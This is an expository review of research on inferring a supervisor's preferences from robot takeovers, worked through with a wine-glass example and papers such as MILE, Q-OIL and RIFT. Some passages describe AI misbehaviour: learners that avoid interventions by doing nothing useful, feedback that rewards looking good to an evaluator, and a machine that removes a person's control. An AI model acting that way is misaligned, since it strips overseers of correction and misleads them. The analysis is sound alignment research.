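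A person's false belief can also make a learner put a reward in the wrong place. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure. So they prefer a step to the left over a path that makes progress. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, infers a large reward for being on the left. A robot with that reward would go there and miss the treasure.

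### Why takeovers reveal only a product

The examples so far ignore the chance that the supervisor drops the glass. To include it, let b_R be the supervisor's belief about the robot's chance of success and b_H their belief about their own. If the payoffs are the same whoever handles the glass, the two options are worth:

- robot: b_R × S + (1 − b_R) × F
- supervisor: b_H × S + (1 − b_H) × F

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value gap:

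value gap = (b_R − b_H) × (S − F)

The first bracket is trust minus self-confidence, both expressed as probabilities. The second is how much more the supervisor values success than failure. Under the softmax rule, the takeover rate depends only on the product of the two brackets, so a learner can work out that product but not either bracket separately.

Each supervisor in this table takes over about 86% of the time.

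| Believed robot success | Believed own success | Success payoff minus failure payoff | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 12 | −1.8 |
| 65% | 95% | 6 | −1.8 |
| 35% | 95% | 3 | −1.8 |

The first supervisor slightly doubts the robot and cares a lot about the glass, while the third seriously doubts the robot and cares much less about the glass. More observations of the same choice would let the learner measure the 86% more precisely, but not tell these people apart.

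If the supervisor always picks the option they think is better, a learner finds out even less. As long as success is worth more than failure, the sign of the gap depends only on which belief is larger, so the supervisor takes over when b_H is greater than b_R. This is the confidence-versus-trust rule. A supervisor who followed it perfectly would make the same choices whether a failure lost 1 point or 1,000, so a learner could not infer the size of the loss from their takeovers.

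The softmax rule also multiplies the gap in value between the options by a setting for how consistently people choose the better one, so a careless supervisor with a lot at stake can behave like a careful one with little at stake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested a learner that first fits this setting and then infers the reward, using simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and optimism.

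Fitting the setting for the supervisor's consistency cannot correct the learner's mistake with the distrusted robot. If the learner has the right payoffs but assumes the supervisor knows the robot is 95% reliable, it values an attempt at +2.4. It then predicts that the supervisor will let the robot try at least half the time, however consistent it assumes they are. The highest takeover rate it can predict is 50%, when it treats the supervisor as choosing at random, but the real rate is 86%.

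The product result depends on the payoffs being the same under both modes. If the effort of manual work reduces the payoff by E, a consistent supervisor takes over only when (b_H − b_R) × (S − F) is greater than E. If E is known, the learner can infer a lower limit on the product from a takeover, but still cannot separate its two factors. If the supervisor expects more blame for the robot's failures than for their own, the learner has another unknown to estimate.

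### Distrust left over from a repaired fault

The examples so far also hold the supervisor's belief fixed, but trust can take time to recover after a repair. Suppose a faulty gripper made the robot drop glasses, which lowered the supervisor's belief to 60%. Engineers have since repaired the gripper, and the robot now succeeds 95% of the time. Between attempts on the glass, the supervisor sees the robot move bottles safely, and each time their belief recovers by a fifth of the remaining gap to 95%.

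| Attempt after the repair | Supervisor's belief | Chance of a takeover | Loss the learner would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 93 |
| 2 | 67% | 72% | 76 |
| 3 | 73% | 57% | 63 |
| 4 | 77% | 44% | 52 |
| 5 | 81% | 34% | 43 |

The last column shows the loss a learner would infer from each takeover rate if it could measure the rate exactly. The real loss is 9 in every row. A learner that gave more weight to recent behaviour would conclude that the supervisor was starting to mind broken glass less, when the supervisor was only finding out that the robot worked.

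A learner that assumes a constant reward would fit one loss to all five attempts, and would estimate it at about 64 if takeovers occur at the rates in the table. Even if the supervisor knew the true success rate from the sixth attempt on, the estimate would fall only to about 27 after 20 more attempts. The learner would still infer a strong fear of breakage long after the supervisor had stopped distrusting the robot.

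This supervisor saw the robot succeed with the bottles. A supervisor who had no way to see its successes, like some operators in the threshold model, might distrust it for much longer, and every takeover in that time would add to the learner's error.

### Silence read as approval

A learner also draws conclusions when a supervisor doesn't take over. But the supervisor may be looking elsewhere, have no time to react or wrongly believe that all is well. The watch officers on the *Royal Majesty* left the autopilot steering towards a shoal. A learner that assumed they knew the ship's position would have inferred that they were content with that course.

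Missed chances to take over can distort the estimate even if the learner models the supervisor's beliefs correctly. Suppose its model includes the supervisor's belief that 60% of attempts succeed, but not the fact that they watch only half of the attempts. The takeover rate falls from 86% to 43%, and the learner fits a loss of about 3.8 instead of 9 because it counts every unwatched attempt as one the supervisor chose to allow.

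People who give explicit approval can make the same kind of mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a case in which an evaluator gives positive feedback because they think a robot has grasped a ball, when the robot is only in front of the ball. Training on such feedback can encourage behaviour that looks good to the evaluator at the expense of what they value.

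Some robots learn directly from the absence of takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied learners whose supervisor can only press an emergency stop. Each step scores −1 if the supervisor presses the stop and 0 otherwise, so the learner scores highest if it is never stopped.

In one test, a simulated spacecraft has to land, and the supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. An existing method, which trains only on interventions, learned to stay away from the ground.

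Pronovost and colleagues explain this by considering every behaviour that keeps interventions to a minimum. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best behaviour remains, but if the supervisor stops only one particular bad action, many behaviours remain, including useless ones. The researchers measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in real reward between any two remaining behaviours. If that difference is small, avoiding interventions is nearly enough to ensure good performance.

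Their analysis assumes that the supervisor knows the best behaviour. If the supervisor distrusts a good robot, a learner that avoids interventions may rule out the best behaviour as well as allow poor ones. In the wine-glass example, the best option is to let the robot move the glass, but the supervisor stops it 86% of the time when it tries.

### A robot that gives up the task

A robot that acts on a false penalty can prevent the supervisor from discovering that their distrust is mistaken. With a fitted loss of 93, the 95% reliable robot calculates the expected value of its own attempt as 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 93 = −1.8 points. It therefore leaves the glass to the supervisor, who never sees the robot succeed and so continues to distrust it.

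Lee and See's closed loop began with an operator who would not use the automation. Here the robot also holds back, so even a supervisor who had become willing to watch it would have nothing to see. The designers might conclude from the lack of takeovers that training had worked.

Improving the robot doesn't necessarily help. Suppose engineers raise its success rate to 99%, and it collects new takeover data from a supervisor who still believes the rate is 60%. The learner now fits a loss of 477, which again makes an attempt worth −1.8. However reliable the robot becomes, the learner fits whatever loss reproduces the supervisor's behaviour, so it values an attempt as low as the supervisor does.

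The robot could escape by keeping the old loss of 93 instead of refitting it, and it would then try the glass once its success rate passed about 97%. It could also start with bottles, as Chen's robot did, and let the supervisor see it succeed. But a robot that has attributed every takeover to the reward has no reason to build trust.

### Behaviour that fits opposite preferences

The product of beliefs and payoffs stays the same if both brackets change sign. A supervisor who wants the glass intact and thinks they are more careful than the robot will take over, and so will a saboteur who wants it broken and thinks the robot is more careful. If the sizes of their beliefs and payoffs match, they take over at the same rate.

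Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They described a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's beliefs, reasoning and biases. They then assumed that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that further observation cannot help. The observer has to find a planner p and a reward R that together produce the behaviour π:

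p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. Without some assumption about the planner, the observer therefore cannot rule out any reward. Whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half the worst possible loss.

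Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that this did not solve the problem. Several absurd explanations are among the simplest. For a supervisor who always stops the robot at the glass, they would include:

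- The supervisor wants nothing, and stopping the robot is just what they do.
- The supervisor values each of their actions for its own sake, including stopping the robot.
- The supervisor dislikes everything they do and always chooses what they dislike most.

A programmer with the full description of the behaviour could write each of these in only a few more lines of code. The reward and planner that most people would find reasonable have to include much more, such as the strength of each of the person's biases. Every reasonable explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the person has exactly the opposite reward and is as bad at pursuing it as they were good at pursuing the original.

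Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that the reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They based this on the complexity of human biases, disagreement about what counts as rational, and the failure of past attempts to find a simple method. This is weaker than a proof, because an explanation can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, which is complex too. It can also contain more information than the behaviour does without being longer, just as a law of physics covers experiments that nobody has run. But the result about opposite rewards does not depend on this inference, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot distinguish a careful supervisor from a saboteur.

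Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The odds are strongly against this, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either.

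Someone who knew Alice could watch her play other hands, particularly ones where she knew what Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that the observer would already be making assumptions about how people reason. They call these assumptions normative because they specify what counts as approximately rational or which rewards are likely. People often agree about each other's preferences, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was "no reason for despair", and hoped that a machine with a minimal set of these assumptions could infer the rest from data.

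They also considered a machine that has decided a person is irrational. If its only aim is to maximise the reward it has inferred, it can gain by taking control away from that person. In the wine-glass case, a robot that correctly attributed a takeover to distrust would expect to gain 2.4 points by preventing the takeover. The payoff table gives no value to the supervisor's right to decide and offers no protection if the robot has overestimated its own reliability.

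### Modest assumptions and extra data

A learner can get a useful estimate of a person's reward from an imperfect model of people. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof requires the person's behaviour to differ from the model at exactly the actions that the learner observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

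They also proved a more hopeful result for behaviour that responds smoothly to the reward:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures the average difference between the person's choices and the model's predictions. The constant c measures how sharply the observed behaviour becomes less likely as the assumed reward changes. If c stays the same, improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward. In tests with simulated biases and with people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

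The distrusted robot is a difficult case for this result because the limit allows a large error. The model's error is already large, since given the real payoffs it predicts takeovers on 8% of attempts, while the supervisor takes over on 86%. The constant c is also small, because breakages are so rare that changing their cost hardly affects the value of an attempt.

Another approach is to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two ways around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Both assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that the person is close to optimal. The other gives the learner some tasks whose rewards it already knows, so that it can learn how the person plans before inferring any rewards.

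The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people finding their way around small grids. The overconfident ones overestimated the chance of a move's most likely result, and the underconfident ones underestimated it. These two kinds are the closest to supervisors who trust a machine too much or too little. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a machine would earn by planning with the reward it had inferred.

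| Simulated person | Assumes optimal choices | Assumes noisy choices | Learns planning from known rewards | Learns planning, starting near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Underconfident and noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

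Learning how people plan did better on average than either fixed assumption. For the overconfident and underconfident people, it was at most about two percentage points better than the fixed assumption that suited them. Its advantage was that the designer did not have to know in advance which assumption to choose, since a wrong choice could reduce the score to 7%.

The learner that had no known rewards needed to start near optimal planning. Without that start, it earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward on average. The neural network that learned the planning also introduced errors. With people who did plan optimally, the two learning methods earned about 86–87%, while a learner with an exact model of their planning earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

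A learner can also use tasks with known rewards to detect a person's false beliefs about how a machine or its surroundings work. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated a person who acted almost optimally given false beliefs about how their actions worked. A standard learner inferred the wrong reward. A learner that first estimated the person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards then inferred the reward accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the learner that estimated beliefs first.

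Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a moon-landing game. The players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was and often crashed. The system used its estimate of their beliefs to infer where they were trying to go, then adjusted their controls. With this help, they landed successfully more often. This suggests that the estimate was useful, but the experiment did not test whether the system could learn what real people wanted, because the researchers already knew the goal of the game.

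Joint estimation has worked under stronger assumptions. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovered both the false beliefs and the rewards of simulated animals searching for food. The method assumed that the animals acted rationally given their beliefs and could be wrong only about a set of task parameters.

A learner that knows about a person's bias may learn more from them than from someone without it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person always moves away from a hole, whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. Bias can help in a similar way in the wine glass example. A consistent supervisor who knows that the robot is 95% reliable and lets it try shows only that a breakage loses less than 57 points. A consistent supervisor who believes that it succeeds 60% of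 the time and takes over shows that a breakage loses more than 4.5 points. A learner that knew both beliefs, and knew that the supervisors had the same payoffs, could conclude that the loss is between 4.5 and 57 points.

These methods depend on a person's beliefs staying fixed while the learner studies them. Reddy and colleagues assumed that a person's beliefs about the controls did not change, which they considered reasonable for someone who had already practised. That assumption does not suit a supervisor who has just seen a fault. If the learner estimates the supervisor's beliefs before the fault and still uses those estimates afterwards, it will again attribute the loss of trust to the reward.

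## Methods for separating beliefs from preferences

Many methods train robots from interventions without representing what the supervisor believes. HG-DAgger copies the supervisor's actions after a takeover, so it treats the supervisor as a near-perfect demonstrator. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward whenever someone intervenes, so it treats every intervention as a sign that the robot behaved badly, even if the supervisor intervened because they still distrusted the robot after a fault was repaired.

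### What the supervisor expects the robot to do

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) adds one belief to the takeover model, the supervisor's expectation of what the robot will do next. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person may take over because they expect the robot to hit the jar and would mind if it broke. They would be less likely to take over if the jar were plastic.

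In MILE, the supervisor decides whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action. They think of an action of their own, usually a good one, and compare its value with the average value of the actions they expect from the robot. For each action *a* that the supervisor might choose, the chance of a takeover is:

P(takeover | a) = Φ(Q(a) − expected Q of the robot's action − c)

Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. Models that use Φ this way are called probit models. Averaging over the actions the supervisor might choose gives the overall chance of a takeover.

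Suppose the robot can approach the jar slowly or fast, and c is 1. A slow approach is worth 2. A fast one is worth −1 if the jar is glass and 1 if it is plastic. With these invented values, the equation gives the following chances of a takeover:

| Jar | Supervisor expects a fast approach 80% of the time | Supervisor expects a fast approach 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 88% | 23% |
| Plastic | 34% | 14% |

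The values and the supervisor's expectations are both unknown, so MILE trains two neural networks. One predicts what the supervisor would do and becomes the robot's policy, and the other predicts what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Under the softmax rule, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the first network can also supply the values in the equation. MILE trains both networks to predict when the supervisor takes over, and also trains the first to match what the supervisor does afterwards.

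A person's corrective actions help separate their preferences from their expectations of the robot. Someone who takes over near a jar and then moves slowly has shown that they prefer a slow approach, whatever they expected the robot to do.

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks, where it scored highest or tied for highest after 15 episodes of training. But the simulated supervisor used MILE's own equation to decide when to intervene, so these tests could not show whether people decide that way. With a real person supervising a robot arm, MILE learned to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each.

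Ten people then supervised the same task. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would intervene. Each participant had first watched three runs by the robot, which the researchers also used to initialize the network that models people's expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume these expectations are accurate, and leave the effect of mistaken ones for future work.

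MILE also models expectations about what the robot will do, but not about whether it will succeed. A supervisor may know exactly how the robot will reach for a wine glass and still wrongly think the glass will slip. MILE gives the reach its true value, so it has no term for this kind of distrust. It also gives the supervisor's own actions their true values, so it can't represent someone who overestimates or underestimates their own skill, though it allows for a supervisor who sometimes chooses badly.

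### Takeovers after stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when real people take over from a robot. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. All had experience controlling robots remotely. The researchers trained a separate program to estimate how close the robot was to success at each moment, then compared the estimates before takeovers with those at other times.

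Before a takeover, the robot's current action was about as good as at other times, but its recent progress was worse. The researchers therefore proposed a model in which the probability of a takeover depends on whether progress over the last few steps is above or below a threshold. They tested the model on takeovers they had not used to fit it. In the table, precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

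| Basis for predicting a takeover | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress was the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. The comparison did not include MILE's probit model, which also uses only the current situation, a limitation Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge. The appendix describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. If they were instructed to do this, the instructions may have contributed to the link between takeovers and stalled progress.

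A supervisor may take over from a stalled robot because they no longer believe it can finish, or because they think it can but do not want to wait. The model has one threshold for both, so it describes when supervisors take over without separating beliefs from preferences. It also uses at most the last 32 steps, so it leaves out distrust caused by a fault in an earlier session.

The same data count against treating supervisors as experts. The researchers' value estimates imply that the rest of the task would take about 3.2 times as long after the average takeover action as after the best action. The figure was 1.9 for actions in full human demonstrations. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. People may have overrated their own skill or preferred a different way of doing the task, but the researchers did not measure self-confidence.

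Teegavarapu and colleagues developed Q-OIL, a learning method that avoids inferring the goal from takeovers. The robot gets its main reward from a separate signal of success, plus a small bonus for the actions people take when they intervene. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions, and its influence fades as takeovers become rarer. When two-armed robots learned to pour coffee beans into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the best alternative in three. A mistaken takeover might slow this robot's learning but would not change its goal. However, somebody has to define success beforehand, as the designers of the trust-inferring robots did.

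### Using what the robot already knows

A robot trained only to avoid interventions can learn useless behaviour, like the simulated spacecraft that stayed away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues address this with RIFT, a method that starts from a policy the robot already has, perhaps learned from demonstrations. RIFT penalises both interventions and departures from that policy, so the robot learns the behaviour closest to what it already did among those that avoid interventions. In the same test, the spacecraft learned to land when trained with RIFT.

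The benefit depends on what the earlier policy has learned. When Pronovost and colleagues started RIFT from a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions, the policy hardly improved, although it already succeeded nearly half the time at the start.

RIFT also coped with delayed interventions and with random errors in them. Distrust is a harder problem because its errors concentrate on the actions the supervisor distrusts. Suppose the robot's earlier policy tries to move the wine glass 90% of the time, and the supervisor stops 86% of its attempts. For a single decision, RIFT's trade-off gives:

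P(try) ∝ 0.9 × e^(−0.86 / ω)

The alternative, leaving the glass alone, never leads to an intervention and keeps its weight of 0.1. The number ω sets how strongly the robot sticks to its earlier policy. If ω is 1, the robot still tries 79% of the time, but if ω is 0.1, it tries only 0.2% of the time. The designers choose ω, and the calculation doesn't show whether the distrust is justified. The experiments could not test this either, because the supervisors were programs that could already do the task.

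### Mistaken beliefs about one's own control

Reddy and colleagues modelled a belief that MILE leaves out, which is what people think their own actions will do. Their method of estimating beliefs from tasks with known rewards uses this equation for the value of an action:

value of an action = expected (immediate reward + later value), averaged over the results the person believes it will have

The learner looks for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable.

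One task with a known reward is not enough to identify these beliefs. If a player always heads for the same landing site, the learner can explain every move by supposing that the player thinks any button leads straight there. With several sites, such as the nine in the moon-landing game, the same beliefs have to explain attempts to reach all of them, which rules this out. In simulations, the researchers also restricted the learner to beliefs in which each action has a result that some real action could produce. This restriction fits someone who confuses left with right, and it made the estimates more accurate when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

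In the moon-landing game, the estimated beliefs corresponded to a slower game than the real one. When the system used them to adjust the controls, the players' average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. A player's belief about how the craft responds is close to self-confidence, because someone who thinks it responds more gently than it does will probably overestimate how well they can land it. But the method does not estimate what a supervisor believes about a robot. That would also require observing the supervisor choose between the robot and manual control in tasks with known rewards.

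### Beliefs about what the robot has done

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* works out when feedback from someone with false beliefs can still reveal what they want. It describes each result by its features, such as whether a glass arrived safely or broke. The person's reward gives each feature a value, and the person scores what they believe happened:

score = believed chance of safe arrival × S + believed chance of breakage × F

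Suppose an evaluator watches the 95% reliable robot reach for the wine glass but can't see how the attempt ends. They think there is a 60% chance that the glass arrived safely and give the attempt −1.8 points. The learner is given S = 3. If it uses the robot's real success rate, it infers that F is −93. If it uses the evaluator's 60% estimate, it correctly infers that F is −9.

The learner can't find F from this score alone without knowing S, since S = 0 and F = −4.5 would fit equally well. In a second attempt, in full view, the glass arrives safely and the evaluator gives 3 points, so S is 3 and F must be −9. Another attempt that left the evaluator 60% sure would have given the learner no new information. More generally, the learner can recover the reward if combinations of the results the person believes in can reproduce every result that is really possible. The beliefs can be false, but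 they have to vary enough, and the learner has to know them.

A person's beliefs can't realistically be known exactly, so the analysis also shows when an approximate model of them is enough. The model must be able to represent every combination of reward and feedback that the person's true beliefs allow, without leaving the reward ambiguous. In one example, an evaluator sees a robot hand and a button from only one side and can't always tell whether they are in the same place. The learner can still recover the reward if it assumes that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation. If it allows a different reward for each orientation, more than one reward fits the feedback.

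The work is theoretical and mostly assumes that people can give numerical scores. For practical use, it proposes building the belief model from a foundation model, a large AI system that developers can adapt to many tasks. A takeover contains less information than a score, and it depends on what the supervisor expects to happen as well as what they think has happened. Designers can collect some of the missing information with simpler measures.

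### Asking for trust and self-confidence

Takeovers reveal only the product of the stakes and the gap between trust and self-confidence, so measuring the gap separately would let the learner work out the stakes. The most direct way to measure it is to ask the supervisor for probabilities: "If the robot tried this 100 times, how often would it succeed? How often would you?" A trust rating of 7 out of 10 is harder to use because it need not mean a 70% chance of success.

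Suppose a supervisor takes over about 86% of the time, which corresponds to a value gap of −1.8 under the softmax rule. If they rate the chance of success at 80% for the robot and 95% for themselves, the difference is −0.15, so success must be worth 12 points more than failure. But when the two ratings are close, small errors in them change this estimate a lot. Rating the robot at 85% would raise it to 18 points, and 90% would raise it to 36.

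Asking supervisors to rate the robot takes little equipment, but it interrupts their work and may make them reconsider relying on the robot. The rating also has to come before they choose whether to take over, because a supervisor who has just taken over may lower their rating to justify the decision.

Researchers have collected ratings of trust and self-confidence since the 1990s. The experiments with plants and the penguin game used these ratings to explain or predict reliance when the goal was already set, so the experiments do not show how well ratings would correct an inferred reward. Stated beliefs also may not fully determine choices, since Van Maanen's students often kept their own answers even though they judged the aid more reliable.

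### Changing the stakes

The learner can also estimate an unknown stake by comparing it with known ones. An experimenter could offer the supervisor different bonuses for the same task, with the same robot, and record how often they take over. If D is the difference in payoff between success and failure, the softmax rule gives:

log-odds of a takeover = β × [(self-confidence − trust) × D − E]

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a takeover divided by the chance of no takeover. Trust and self-confidence are the believed chances of success, E is the effort of manual control, and β is how consistently the supervisor chooses the better option.

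| Points at stake | Takeover rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 12 | 86% | 1.8 |
| Unknown | 95% | 3.0 |

In this invented example, six extra points raise the log-odds by 1.2. The unknown stake raises them by another 1.2, so it must be worth about 18 points. The learner does not need to know β, E or either belief, as long as they stay the same. But if trust equals self-confidence, the stakes have no effect on takeovers and the method can't work.

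This method also needs a lot of data. With 100 decisions at each of the three stakes, the estimate of 18 would still have a standard error of about 4 points. Over 300 decisions, the supervisor would see many successes and failures, which would probably change their trust. A higher bonus might also make them try harder, which could raise their self-confidence. The comparison also assumes that they care about bonus points the same way they care about a real glass.

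In the moon-landing experiment, the researchers knew the reward for each landing site, but they varied the goal rather than the amount at stake, so the experiment is only a partial precedent. Chen and colleagues set different payoffs for different objects, but people's beliefs about the robot also differed between objects, so either the payoffs or the beliefs could explain the differences in takeovers.

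### Showing the robot's record

Accurate information about the robot's reliability should reduce takeovers by supervisors who step in because they underestimate it. It should not change the behavior of supervisors who already know how reliable the robot is and take over because they greatly dislike broken glass.

The two supervisors below take over equally often before seeing any record. The first believes the robot succeeds 60% of the time and counts a breakage as −9. The second knows it succeeds 95% of the time but counts a breakage as −93.

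| Supervisor | Takeovers before seeing the record | Takeovers after accepting the record |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the robot | 86% | 8% |
| Greatly dislikes breakages | 86% | 86% |

The test is less clear if people only partly believe the record. If the first supervisor's estimate rises to 80% instead of 95%, they would take over 35% of the time. A learner that assumed they had fully accepted the record would then infer a loss of 45, which is closer than 93 but still five times the correct value of 9.

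Short records may have little effect on someone with firm opinions. Suppose the supervisor gives their initial estimate of 60% the same weight as ten observed attempts, as in Guo and Yang's trust model. A record of 19 successes in 20 attempts raises their estimate to only 83%, and it would take 57 successes in 60 to reach 90%. Collecting that many attempts can be slow or dangerous, and a record from easy conditions could make people trust the robot too much in hard ones.

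A supervisor who accepts that the robot succeeds 95% of the time may still take over because they think they never drop anything. Showing supervisors both the robot's record and their own would help correct their beliefs about both.

Several experiments have given people information about a machine's performance. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students who received feedback after each decision used a good aid more effectively. Korkmaz and Bıyık showed every participant three runs by the robot, so their study can't show how seeing the runs changed takeovers. To test preferences using a machine's performance record, researchers would need to compare takeovers before and after people see the record, or between people who see it and people who don't.

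### Replaying what the robot would have done

A supervisor who takes over from a robot doesn't see what it would have done otherwise. If the robot has stored its plan, a simulator could run the plan from the moment of the takeover and show the result to the supervisor, who could then judge what the robot would have done instead of what they feared it would do.

Suppose the replay shows the robot carrying the glass safely across the table. If the supervisor says they would have been happy with that, they probably took over because they expected something worse. If they still object, perhaps because the robot carried the glass over someone's laptop, they have revealed a preference about how it does the task. If the replay shows the glass breaking, the takeover was probably sensible, but the learner still has no measure of how much the supervisor minds broken glass.

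A single successful replay is weak evidence of reliability. If a robot with a 60% success rate and one with a 95% success rate are equally likely beforehand, one success raises the probability of the more reliable robot only to 61%. Several replays from the same starting point would be more informative, but they depend on an accurate simulator. If the real hand sometimes lets glass slip and the simulated one never does, justified distrust would look like a mistake. Knowing the result may also change how people remember what they expected, so it would be better to ask for their prediction before the replay.

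Some of the data needed for replays already exist. MILE's records include both the action the robot would have taken and the supervisor's correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the estimated values of the two actions and found that people's corrections were often no better than the robot's actions. That comparison can identify takeovers that may have been mistakes, but it uses the researchers' measure of success, so it can't show whether the supervisor objected to something the measure leaves out.

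### Asking for the reason

The learner can also ask the supervisor why they took over. The options could include expecting a failure, disliking how the robot did the task, wanting to do it by hand, and needing to change the goal. The answers could rule out explanations that ratings miss, such as enjoying manual control. A more precise question is "Would you have let the robot continue if you had been certain it would succeed?" Someone who answers yes was worried about failure. They may have overestimated its likelihood or been especially concerned about its consequences, so the learner would still need to ask how likely they thought it was.

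People may unintentionally give the wrong reason for taking over, or choose the one that sounds most sensible. Suppose distrust of the robot and dislike of its methods cause equal numbers of takeovers. If 90% of the people who took over out of distrust say so, but half of those who took over out of dislike also say it was distrust, only 64% of the "distrust" answers are correct. Asking the same people more often would not remove that bias.

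Xu's drone study covered part of this list, but his supervisors pressed buttons to record changes in their trust, not their reasons for each takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık surveyed participants after their study about how well the method worked and how satisfied they were, but those answers would not explain individual takeovers.

Asking after every takeover could also produce careless answers, much as repeated approval requests tire users of AI agents. At a takeover rate of 86%, a supervisor would have to answer 86 questions in 100 attempts. Asking after a random tenth of takeovers would reduce this to about nine, which is enough to notice a common reason but not to explain each takeover.
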